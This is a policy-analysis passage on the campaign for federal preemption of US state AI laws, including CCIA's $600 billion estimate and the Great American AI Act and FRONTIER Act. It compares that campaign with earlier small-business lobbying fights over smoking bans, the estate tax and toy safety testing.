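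The startup argument is weakest for frontier laws whose main duties start at $500 million in revenue. Even if all fifty states passed such a law, a ten-person company would be exempt from those duties in every state. The extra compliance work would fall on companies like OpenAI, which asked the Trump administration for preemption in March 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025).

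Some laws on development do apply to small companies, though. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, with no exemption for small developers. AB 412, the copyright-tracking bill that Engine opposes, could also apply to them. If several states passed different versions of these laws, a startup training a small image generator would have good reason to want a single national rule.

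### The ten-year moratorium

Preemption first came close to passing in the summer of 2025. On 14 May, a House committee approved a provision that would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Republicans put it in a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority.

Supporters of the moratorium on state AI regulation relied heavily on arguments about small companies. The American Innovators Network wrote in *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation* that complying with a patchwork of state laws "on a paper-thin budget" had become "a complete barrier to entry for startups". The investor Joe Lonsdale argued for the moratorium in *Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups*. Richards, of the US Chamber of Commerce, called the patchwork a "tax on mom-and-pop shops". Engine also sent a letter to the House,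 which included it in a hearing record with letters from regional business groups.

The claim about a "complete barrier" was wrong, since hundreds of AI startups were raising money every year. But the moratorium would have given some small companies relief, because it covered laws on the use of AI as well as laws on models. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) cites an estimate by the consumer group Public Citizen that the moratorium would have blocked at least 200 laws, including rules on deepfakes and self-driving vehicles.

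Opponents objected that Congress was offering nothing in place of the state laws. The National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter from civil rights and consumer groups, called the scope of preemption "sweeping". *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a paper on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, warned that preemption could even block lawsuits by people injured or defrauded by an AI system.

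Because the moratorium was in a budget bill, where every provision must affect federal spending or revenue, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tied it to federal broadband money. Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, says his revised text nominally covered $500 million in new funds but probably put the whole $42.5 billion programme at risk. A state that kept its AI laws might have lost money for rural internet connections.

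Cruz then agreed to a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, that shortened the ban to five years. Engine reports that she abandoned the deal at the last moment and Cruz gave up on the provision. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption in principle, because Cruz had already conceded.

### CCIA's $600 billion

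That November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to the Center for American Progress. S&P Global (2025) reported that Trump, Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce supported another moratorium. On 28 November, CCIA published its estimate that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. CCIA suggested the money could pay for a $2,500 cheque to every adult citizen.

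Extra tax revenue makes up $561 billion, most of the total. CCIA started with a forecast from Penn Wharton that AI will raise American economic output by 1.5 percent by 2035. It then assumed that the government would collect 17.3 percent of the additional output each year. In 2035, for example, output would be $659 billion higher and tax revenue $114 billion higher.

But CCIA treated Penn Wharton's forecast of the effect of AI as the effect of preemption. That would be correct only if AI added nothing to the economy while states could regulate it. CCIA's own paper contradicts this, reporting that workers who use AI are already 15 percent more productive. If preemption accounted for a tenth of the forecast gain, the extra revenue would be about $56 billion.

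The other $39 billion is savings on government contracts. CCIA expected the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. It assumed that preemption would increase the use of AI among contractors by 20 percent, multiplied this by the 15 percent productivity gain, and concluded that the services would cost 3 percent less. The calculation works only if an additional 20 of every 100 workers start using AI. If 40 of every 100 already used it, a 20 percent increase would add eight more, and the savings would be about $16 billion. CCIA presented no evidence for the 20 percent figure. The estimate also requires contractors to pass on all their savings to the government.

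CCIA had published a much lower estimate six months earlier, while Congress was considering the first moratorium. *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the benefit at up to $269 billion, including $204 billion in tax revenue. By November, CCIA had lowered its figure for the productivity gain from 25 to 15 percent, but it had also switched to different economic forecasts, which nearly tripled the estimated tax revenue. So large a change in six months suggests that the method can produce almost any number, depending on the assumptions.

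Neither paper estimates what state laws cost a startup, and the best-known figure in the preemption debate doesn't measure the harm to small companies. That figure came from CCIA, which CFO Dive notes lobbies for large companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, though their interest doesn't make the estimate wrong.

### Preemption without Congress

Congress left preemption out of the defence bill, and Trump turned to executive action. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, quotes his November 2025 demand for one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, Trump argued that differing state rules make compliance harder, particularly for startups. He told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous"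 laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. In *Preemption, Explained*, a discussion that Andreessen Horowitz published, the lawyer Allon Kedem described three ways federal law can displace state law. Congress can say so expressly, a company may be unable to obey both laws, or federal rules may be so extensive that they leave no room for the states. All three require a federal law, and no federal law governed AI development.

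The administration also pressured individual states. In a letter on 12 February 2026, the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, the frontier bill written by Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked in sales at Google. Since the bill would have cost small firms almost nothing, the letter makes more sense as an attempt to stop states from regulating frontier developers at all than as a defense of startups.

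Fiefia withdrew the bill, according to Keith, and plans to reintroduce it next session. In June he won a Republican primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5 percent of the vote, Broadband Breakfast reports, though many things besides AI may have influenced voters.

On 20 March, the White House published a nonbinding legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The privacy group EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", Broadband Breakfast reported. Andreessen Horowitz discussed the framework in *Catching up on the current moment*, which ends with a segment on why Little Tech "needs to stay engaged".

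The next measure, a policy statement proposed by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), divided the supporters of preemption. The FTC, which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, asked for comments on the proposal on 1 July. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains the FTC's reasoning. Users expect an AI system to pursue the goals they set, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers the answers towards another goal. If a state law requires this, the FTC argued, federal law overrides the state law where the two conflict.

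Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) notes that the FTC also repeated the argument about a patchwork of 50 discordant state frameworks. Engine (2026) objected that the proposed policy statement was likely to put AI startups in "an untenable position" and work against national uniformity. A startup that obeyed a state law might be breaking federal law in the FTC's view. If it ignored the state law, the state could sue it, and a court might decide years later that the FTC had been wrong. A large company could afford to fight that case. EPIC made a more basic objection in its comments to the FTC (2026), arguing that the agency has no authority to preempt state law.

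### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It was the first of these attempts that offered detailed federal duties in exchange for preemption. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

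According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors gave the need for uniformity as one of their reasons. Trahan told Hendrix, in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), that a single standard made sense for training a model but that states should keep full authority over its use in areas such as hiring, housing and health care. She would accept preemption only with "the strongest possible federal standard", because otherwise it would just be a moratorium. She also said the three-year limit would force Congress to reconsider.

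This division would have kept many state safeguards in place, but it largely defeats the argument about small firms. The therapy chatbot startup would still have had to follow the laws in Illinois and Nevada, and a company selling hiring software would still have had to follow Colorado's new law. The main direct benefit for small developers would have been relief from AB 2013, which Trahan's office listed among the laws the draft would displace.

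Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would use the preemption clause to challenge other kinds of state laws in court. Trahan's assurances about laws on use depended on how judges would interpret the word "development".

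The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with four other members of the House, was narrower. The only new state duties on developers it would bar are those on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315. It would probably void the version of Utah's bill that Fiefia wants to bring back. It would change almost nothing for startups that have never trained a frontier model.

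A single federal law would probably have only a tiny effect, if any, on the prices startups pay OpenAI or Anthropic. Startups might benefit indirectly if the law lowered those companies' costs and they passed on the savings, but the duties are cheap relative to the companies' revenue, and the three state laws are already very similar.

### How states and consumer groups replied

Supporters of state laws disputed that Congress was choosing between fifty sets of rules and one. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* describes the choice as between state laws and "essentially zero enduring federal AI law". This was a fair description of the 2025 moratorium, but not of the Great American AI Act, which would have created federal duties for large developers.

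Fiefia defended state laws by arguing that they let legislators try different approaches before Congress settles on one. He also told the news service Pluribus that he and other state lawmakers were working together because of concern about a patchwork. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar, which shows that states can coordinate. Their similarity is weaker evidence for coordination on laws about how AI is used, since states differ over therapy chatbots.

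Public Citizen argued that AI companies were thriving under existing state laws, citing valuations of $300 billion for OpenAI and $14 billion for Perplexity. These figures make it hard to believe that state laws had crippled the industry. But such companies can easily hire lawyers, so their success is weak evidence of how the laws affect a firm with ten employees.

The evidence from small businesses is also limited. Crenshaw reports that 65 percent of small businesses worry about the costs of conflicting state and local AI laws, but this does not measure what those laws cost them. Many small businesses use AI only for tasks such as writing advertisements, which few of the laws that MultiState identified would restrict. A better survey would ask owners which state law had cost them money, and how much.

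### What a ceiling or a floor would give startups

Most preemption proposals would have set a ceiling, meaning that states could not add to the federal rules on the same subject. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours stricter AI rules, complained to Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would change the FRONTIER Act to floor preemption, so that stronger state laws would remain in force.

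The table shows how three of the proposals would affect different companies, assuming courts read each one roughly as its sponsors intended.

| Company | Ten-year moratorium | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract-review startup that pays for its model | Free of a few minor duties | No real change | No real change |
| Therapy chatbot startup | Probably free of the bans in Illinois and Nevada | Bans remain | Bans remain |
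| Startup that trains a small generative model | Free of California's training data summary | Free of the summary for three years | Summary probably still required |
| Frontier developer with $600 million in revenue | No state frontier laws and no federal one | One federal law for three years | Federal law plus any stronger state laws |

The large developer stands to gain the most if Congress sets a ceiling on frontier rules and to lose the most if it sets a floor. The choice hardly matters for the first two startups, because both bills leave laws on the use of AI unchanged.

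The difference would matter a lot if Congress ever preempted those laws too. Suppose it regulated hiring software and exempted developers with fewer than 50 employees. A 12-person startup would be exempt everywhere under a ceiling, but a state could still cover it under a floor, since a law that protects more job applicants is presumably stronger. Under a floor, the startup would still have to check every state's law.

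A floor could still reduce the number of different rules, because it would override weaker state laws. Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, suggested at a debate on 1 December that Congress should match the strongest protections the states have adopted. Few states would then have a reason to go further. But a startup might find such a law more expensive than the patchwork of state laws, especially if it sold only in states that previously had no AI law.

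Courts or regulators would also have to decide which state laws count as stronger than the federal one. A state might require companies to report incidents within 24 hours but define an incident more narrowly than Congress does. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about which law protects people better, and small companies would be least able to afford the legal costs of that disagreement.

### Prospects after the November elections

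The November elections made a federal ceiling on state AI rules much less likely. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trahan has more allies in the new Congress than Obernolte does, so she has less need to offer preemption in exchange for Republican votes. Her new version of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

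She still needs some of those votes because most bills need 60 to get past a Senate filibuster, four more than the Democrats have. Trump could also veto a law that leaves stronger state rules in place. In August, a Fortune commentary, *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), warned that the fight over preemption could derail needed legislation. At the debate on 1 December, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and Butler did not expect one. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, expected some progress but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

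Schruers also said that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the industry wanted a harmonised national approach. A federal floor might satisfy him if states then stopped adding rules, but that seems unlikely. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and many of the winning candidates had promised action on data centres and digital surveillance. Utah's legislature may well take up Fiefia's bill again before Congress votes on a law that would displace it.

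## Earlier campaigns fought in the name of small business

Large companies and rich families fought laws in the name of small business long before the AI bills. Some of those campaigns left evidence that the AI debate mostly lacks, such as internal company documents, tax returns and years of sales figures. Small businesses turned out to have little to fear from some of the laws and good reason to complain about others.

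### Why politicians listen

In Gallup's yearly polls, about two in three Americans say they have a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in small business, while fewer than one in five say the same of big business. Every electoral district has small businesses, so any legislator may hear from a restaurant owner or farmer who votes there.

Federal law also gives small firms a formal role. The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires agencies to review proposed rules that would significantly affect small entities, as the US Small Business Administration (SBA) Office of Advocacy explains in its *Report on the Regulatory Flexibility Act, FY 2010* (2010). For such rules, agencies must consider less burdensome alternatives, such as an exemption or a later deadline, but they don't have to choose one. The Office of Advocacy, which is independent within the SBA, monitors whether agencies comply.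 Its head told Congress in *Assessing the Regulatory and Administrative Burdens on America’s Small Businesses* (2010) that protecting small firms from unfair burdens was his top priority.

The act covers federal agencies, not legislatures, so it did not apply to SB 1047 or Colorado's AI Act. But it gives part of the government a continuing interest in figures on what rules cost small firms, and lobbyists can use those figures too.

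### Restaurants and smoking bans

Restaurant smoking bans applied to even the smallest cafés, so owners had reason to ask how the bans would affect their business. Tobacco companies worried instead that people who could not smoke at dinner might buy fewer cigarettes.

In *Tobacco industry manipulation of the hospitality industry to maintain smoking*, Dearlove, Bialous and Glantz studied industry documents made public through lawsuits. They found that the tobacco industry, led by Philip Morris, gave money to restaurant and hotel associations and created new ones where no existing association would help. According to *Hotel smoking policies and their implementation*, tobacco companies funded and worked with more than 65 American hospitality groups. From 1989, Philip Morris encouraged these businesses to use ventilation systems to "accommodate" both smokers and non-smokers, as an alternative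 to a smoking ban.

The campaign's main prediction was that restaurants would lose customers. Researchers could check this by comparing a town's reported taxable restaurant sales before and after a smoking ban. Dearlove and colleagues concluded that complete bans either had no effect on revenue or increased it. Some studies found losses, but tobacco companies or their allies had paid for most of them, and almost none appeared in peer-reviewed journals. However, townwide sales can hide losses at individual bars whose regulars came to smoke.

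Many restaurant owners probably believed the forecast of lost business. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* describes the industry as convincing them with false information. The owners were in much the same position as the founders who signed Y Combinator's letter believing that SB 1047 could send them to jail for failing to foresee misuse.

Dearlove and colleagues advised health campaigners to assume, with rare exceptions, that when they talked to an organised restaurant association, they were talking to the tobacco industry. That may have been sound advice about whom to trust, but it could not settle whether smoking bans hurt restaurants. The sales figures settled that, and they would have been equally strong evidence against a forecast of losses funded by restaurants themselves.

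### Family farms and the estate tax

The federal estate tax applies to the wealth people leave when they die, above an exempt amount. Opponents say it forces families to sell farms and businesses to pay the tax. This can happen in principle, because a farmer may own valuable land but have little cash.

*Effects of the Federal Estate Tax on Farms and Small Businesses*, a Congressional Budget Office paper (McClelland, 2005), used tax returns to compare each estate's tax bill with its liquid assets. Heirs could use these assets, such as cash, shares and bonds, to pay the tax without selling any of the farm. In 2000, about 52,000 estates owed the tax, and 1,659 of them belonged to farmers. Only 138 of those farmers' estates had a tax bill larger than their liquid assets.

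He then calculated how many estates would have been affected in 2000 if the exemption had been higher. "Family business" estates here are those that claimed a special deduction for family-owned businesses.

| Exemption | Farm estates owing tax | Of these, short of liquid assets | Family business estates owing tax | Of these, short of liquid assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual law ($650,000 or $675,000) | 1,659 | 138 | 485 | 164 |
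| $1.5 million | 300 | 27 | 223 | 82 |
| $2 million | 123 | 15 | 135 | 62 |
| $3.5 million | 65 | 13 | 94 | 41 |

The counts of estates without enough liquid assets to pay the tax are upper limits, because the returns left out money in some trusts that heirs could have used. Estates that fell short also did not always have to sell the farm or business, since some could spread the tax over 15 years. The farm figures are also rough because almost 40 percent of the estates that McClelland classified as farmers' reported no farm assets, and he may have missed farmers whose returns listed another occupation.

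The complaint was stronger for family businesses than for farms. A third of the family business estates that owed tax were short of liquid assets, compared with 8 percent of the farm estates. McClelland also thought the tax might discourage owners from investing during their lives, an effect that a count of forced sales would not include.

Farms were nevertheless prominent in the campaign. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that supports the tax, points out that the American Farm Bureau Federation told the New York Times in 2001 that it could not cite a single farm sold to pay the tax. A family might have sold its farm without the federation hearing of it, but a national farmers' organisation was well placed to find an example.

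Some of the richest families in the country also worked for repeal of the estate tax. Public Citizen (2006) named 18 of them in a report with another campaign group. Lincoln, in *Spending Millions to Save Billions*, calculated for Public Citizen that these families would save $71.6 billion if the tax ended. Public Citizen opposed repeal, and so did life insurers, which had a financial interest in the tax because they sell policies to people who expect to owe it. The Washington Examiner's *The Media's Favorite Tax* complained that reporters ignored the insurers' lobbying.

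The campaign held out for full repeal of the estate tax in 2000, even when a compromise would have exempted nearly all farmers and business owners. Johnston (2000), in *Democrats’ Estate Tax Plan Is Little Known*, reported that President Clinton would sign a bill letting them leave $2 million tax-free, or $4 million for a couple. Their lobbyists in Washington kept backing full repeal, and many of the owners seemed not to know about the offer. On McClelland's figures, even a plain $2 million exemption would have cut the number of farm estates owing tax by 93 percent, but the largest fortunes needed full repeal to escape it.

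Congress eventually raised the exemption far beyond what Clinton had offered. It was $13.61 million in 2024, when the USDA Economic Research Service's *Federal Estate Taxes* forecast that 141 of 41,104 farm estates would owe any estate tax. Those 141 would owe a combined $1.1 billion, an average of nearly $8 million each.

The estate tax exemption was due to fall by about half in 2026. The American Farm Bureau Federation (2025) warned that this would put the future of thousands of farm families in doubt. The USDA Economic Research Service had estimated that it would raise the number of farm estates owing tax in 2026 from 120 to 424. At that rate, another 3,000 estates would owe tax over about ten years, and owing tax does not necessarily mean losing the farm. Congress raised the exemption again, to $15 million per person, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *The Federal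 Estate Tax*.

### Online sellers and the large platforms

The Connected Commerce Council, funded in part by Amazon and Google, presented itself as a voice for small firms that sell and advertise online. In 2021 and 2022 it campaigned against the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill to stop the largest platforms from favouring their own products. Reporters who contacted businesses on its membership list found some that had never heard of the council.

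The bill would have placed duties only on a handful of very large platforms, not on small sellers. The council argued that small sellers would suffer if Amazon or Google had to change services they relied on. This could have happened, just as SB 1047 could have made Meta withhold a model. But other small firms wanted the bill because they thought the platforms treated them unfairly. Yelp, where Luther Lowe worked before he joined Y Combinator, also supported it.

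Congress never passed the bill, so nobody found out who was right about its effects. The membership list was a poor substitute for asking sellers which services they used and what they expected to lose.

### Toy makers and the 2008 safety law

Small toy makers had a much better case against the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act. Congress passed it in 2008, after companies including Mattel had recalled millions of toys, many for lead paint. The law set strict lead limits for children's products and required all their makers, from Mattel to a person carving wooden trains in a garage, to have them tested by an approved outside laboratory.

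Testing is a fixed cost for each kind of toy. If it costs $500 to test a wooden train, a workshop that makes 100 trains has to add $5 to the price of each, while a factory that makes 500,000 adds a tenth of a cent. The workshop may also make 30 different toys in small numbers and need a test for each kind.

The law also let a manufacturer use its own laboratory if the regulator was satisfied that the company could not influence the results. In 2009 the regulator approved several laboratories owned by Mattel, one of the companies whose recalls had led to the law. Mattel could therefore test its own toys, while a workshop that had never recalled anything had to pay an outside laboratory. The Little Tech Agenda warns that rules can favour established firms, and this case fits that warning better than SB 1047 does.

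Small toy makers formed the Handmade Toy Alliance, which accepted the need for safe toys but asked Congress to change the testing rules. The German toy maker Selecta stopped selling in the United States and blamed the cost of testing. The regulator repeatedly postponed parts of the testing requirement, and Congress amended the law in 2011. The amendment exempted companies with up to $1 million in annual revenue from some outside testing of products they made in batches of up to 7,500. These companies still had to obey the lead limits and pay for outside tests for the most serious hazards, such as lead paint.

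Small makers had objected to a specific cost, which Congress could address without repealing the law. They got much of what they had asked for, and parents kept most of the law's protection.

### The $1.75 trillion estimate

The toy makers could cite their laboratory bills, but campaigns against regulation in general need an estimate of its total cost. For years the best known was $1.75 trillion, for federal regulation in the United States in 2008. It came from *The Impact of Federal Regulatory Costs on Small Firms* (2010), which the economists Nicole Crain and Mark Crain wrote for the SBA Office of Advocacy. The report also estimated that firms with fewer than 20 employees paid $10,585 per employee each year, 36 percent more than firms with at least 500.

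Members of Congress cited the total in support of bills to restrain regulators. In April 2011 the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, published a detailed critique of it, *Analysis of an Estimate of the Total Costs of Federal Regulations*.

"Economic" regulations, such as tariffs and rules on prices and products, accounted for $1.236 trillion, more than 70 percent of the total. Crain and Crain derived this figure from an index of "regulatory quality" rather than by adding up the costs of the rules. The index, by researchers at the World Bank and the Brookings Institution, combines experts' ratings with surveys of businesses. Using data on 25 developed countries, Crain and Crain estimated that a country with a score one point higher would have 9.4 percent more output per person. The United States scored 1.579, and they took 2.5 to represent the least possible regulation,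 which left a gap of 0.921 points. Multiplying the gap by 9.4 percent gave 8.7 percent, and 8.7 percent of an economy of $14.2 trillion is about $1.236 trillion.

Aart Kraay, one of the index's creators, told Crain and Crain that they had misread it. The index measures how good people think a country's regulation is, not how little of it there is. Finland and Sweden scored above the United States. One of the expert ratings considered whether a country had the business laws it needed, and one of the surveys asked whether its policy against monopolies was too lax, so a country could presumably improve its score on either by regulating more.

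Kraay also said that the index has no fixed maximum, so 2.5 was not a real target. The Congressional Research Service compared the United States with Ireland, the highest-scoring country that year at 1.915. That reduced the estimated cost of economic regulation to $448 billion and would have brought the overall total to about $960 billion. This calculation still assumes that a higher score means less regulation.

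The link between the index and output was fragile too. Countries with well-regarded regulation tend to have other good institutions, and it is hard to tell which of them makes people richer. The Congressional Research Service asked Crain and Crain for their data but did not receive it, so it ran a similar analysis with 30 countries, replacing a measure of school enrolment with two measures of the population's age. The effect of the index disappeared. Taken literally, the new result implied that improving American regulation to Ireland's level would raise output by $2.14 per person, or roughly $650 million for the whole country. The estimate was too imprecise to show that regulation costs little, but the change in the result showed how much the original finding depended on the choice of variables.

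Crain and Crain replied that the index did track the amount of regulation in practice, and that its documentation gave a range of about −2.5 to 2.5. They also said they needed the cost of all regulation, which they could not get by comparing one regulated country with another. That explains why they wanted an unregulated benchmark, but the index did not contain one. CCIA's $600 billion estimate for federal preemption has a similar weakness, since it treats the whole forecast benefit of AI as the benefit of removing state laws.

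The other parts of the total had smaller problems. For environmental rules, Crain and Crain used only the top of the government's range of estimates. For tax paperwork, they may have counted too few hours but assumed too high an hourly cost. They left out the benefits of regulation because the Office of Advocacy had not asked for them. The White House budget office estimated that each year, 98 major rules from the decade to September 2008 cost $51 billion to $60 billion and produced benefits of $126 billion to $663 billion.

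Critics also exaggerated. The Center for Progressive Reform called the $1.75 trillion figure "several orders of magnitude" larger than the budget office's estimate. By the center's own conversion, that estimate was $62 billion to $73 billion, so the $1.75 trillion figure was about 25 times as large, a little over one order of magnitude. The budget office had also counted only major rules from a ten-year period.

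### What the estimate said about small firms

The dispute over the total had surprisingly little to do with small firms. A summary by the SBA Office of Advocacy (2010) breaks down the estimated cost per employee:

| Type of regulation | Fewer than 20 employees | 20–499 employees | 500 or more employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | $4,120 | $4,750 | $5,835 |
| Environmental | $4,101 | $1,294 | $883 |
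| Tax compliance | $1,584 | $760 | $517 |
| Workplace safety and homeland security | $781 | $650 | $520 |
| Total | $10,585 | $7,454 | $7,755 |

Economic regulation, the largest and most doubtful item, cost small firms less per employee than large ones. Excluding it, the smallest firms would have paid about $6,470 per employee, more than three times the largest firms' $1,920. A critic could therefore reject the $1.75 trillion total and still accept that small firms bear a heavier burden. *Small Businesses Decry Regulation* reported that economists disagreed about the size of the extra burden but agreed that it existed.

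Most of the remaining gap comes from environmental rules, which cost a small chemical plant far more than a software company. An average across all industries is therefore a poor guide to a startup's costs. Trebbi and colleagues even found that the smallest firms spent the lowest share of their wage bill on compliance.

Large estimates of the cost of federal regulation remained in use after the criticism. Crain and Crain put the cost at $2.028 trillion in a later study for the National Association of Manufacturers. The Congressional Research Service's *Methods of Estimating the Total Cost of Federal Regulations* notes that $1.439 trillion of that again came from comparing whole economies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Hairball* defended such work by arguing that the government has no reliable total of its own. In April 2026, Reason's *Federal Regulatory Compliance Costs $2 Trillion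 Annually* quoted the institute's latest figure, "at least $2.153 trillion". The institute is right that an official total would be useful, but the lack of one does not make these estimates more accurate.

### Four tests for a small-business claim

These cases suggest four questions to ask when a campaign speaks for small firms.

| Case | Does the rule reach small firms? | Who pays for the campaign? | Would an exemption satisfy it? | Did the forecast harm appear? |
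|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking bans | Yes | Largely tobacco companies | Probably not | No overall loss of sales |
| Estate tax | A few farms, more family businesses | Very rich families, among others | No | Very few farms at risk |
| Platform bill | Only indirectly | Amazon and Google, among others | It already left small firms out | Unknown, since it never passed |
| Toy safety law | Yes | Mainly small makers | Largely | Yes, for some makers |

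The easiest question to answer is usually whether the rule covers small firms, because the answer is in the text. If the rule doesn't cover them, the campaign has to explain how harm to large firms would spread to small ones. Engine did this for SB 1047 when it described startups losing suppliers, but Y Combinator's warning about "pedestrian software" included no such explanation.

A claim's source of funding is a reason to check it more carefully, but doesn't prove it false. If restaurant sales had fallen, the tobacco companies would have been right. Checking who funded a claim is most useful when the funder and the small firms want different things, as the richest families and ordinary farmers did after Clinton made his offer.

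An exemption separates those interests better than a list of donors does. The toy makers wanted relief from a particular cost and mostly stopped objecting when they got it. A campaign that continues after small firms are exempt must have some other objection, which may be sincere. A person can think taxing inheritance is wrong whatever the size of the estate. Similarly, the American Innovators Network still complained about a patchwork of state laws after New York's RAISE Act was narrowed. But the campaign should then defend its other objection openly, since the hardship of small firms is no longer a good argument for it.

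The most convincing test of a campaign's warnings is whether the predicted harm appears, though it is also the slowest. It needs a forecast that someone could prove wrong, such as a fall in restaurant sales within a year, and "stifling innovation" is too vague to check.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The best-documented campaigns are a biased sample. Historians know so much about the tobacco companies because lawsuits forced them to release their files, and trade associations that told the truth don't become the subject of exposés. Three doubtful campaigns and one honest one therefore can't show how often small-business claims are false.

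AI startups also depend on large companies in a way that restaurants never depended on Philip Morris. A café could sell just as much coffee if cigarettes became scarce, but Puma.tech could not easily replace the open models it builds on. Even if a bill does not cover startups, the indirect harm it could do to them deserves more attention than indirect harm did in the fight over smoking.

Unlike the tobacco companies, which did not own the restaurants they claimed to protect, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator make money when their startups do well. Their interests overlap with those of startups much more than the tobacco industry's did with those of restaurants, but not completely, because both investors also hold shares in OpenAI. They campaigned under their own names, although Andreessen Horowitz also backed groups with other names.

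Small restaurants usually stay small, and Congress could safely assume the same of most toy workshops. But a startup can go from ten employees to a frontier training run within a few years, as xAI nearly did. An exemption that suits a startup today may therefore soon cover a company with a dangerous model, or stop covering one that still has little revenue.

The fourth test is hardest to apply to AI. Thousands of restaurants reported their sales before and after smoking bans, but SB 1047 never took effect, and SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026. If startup investment in California falls, the cause could just as easily be interest rates or investors' changing views of AI as the law. A useful study would have to measure something the law affects more directly, such as how many large models developers release openly or what they charge small customers, and it would need several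 years of data.
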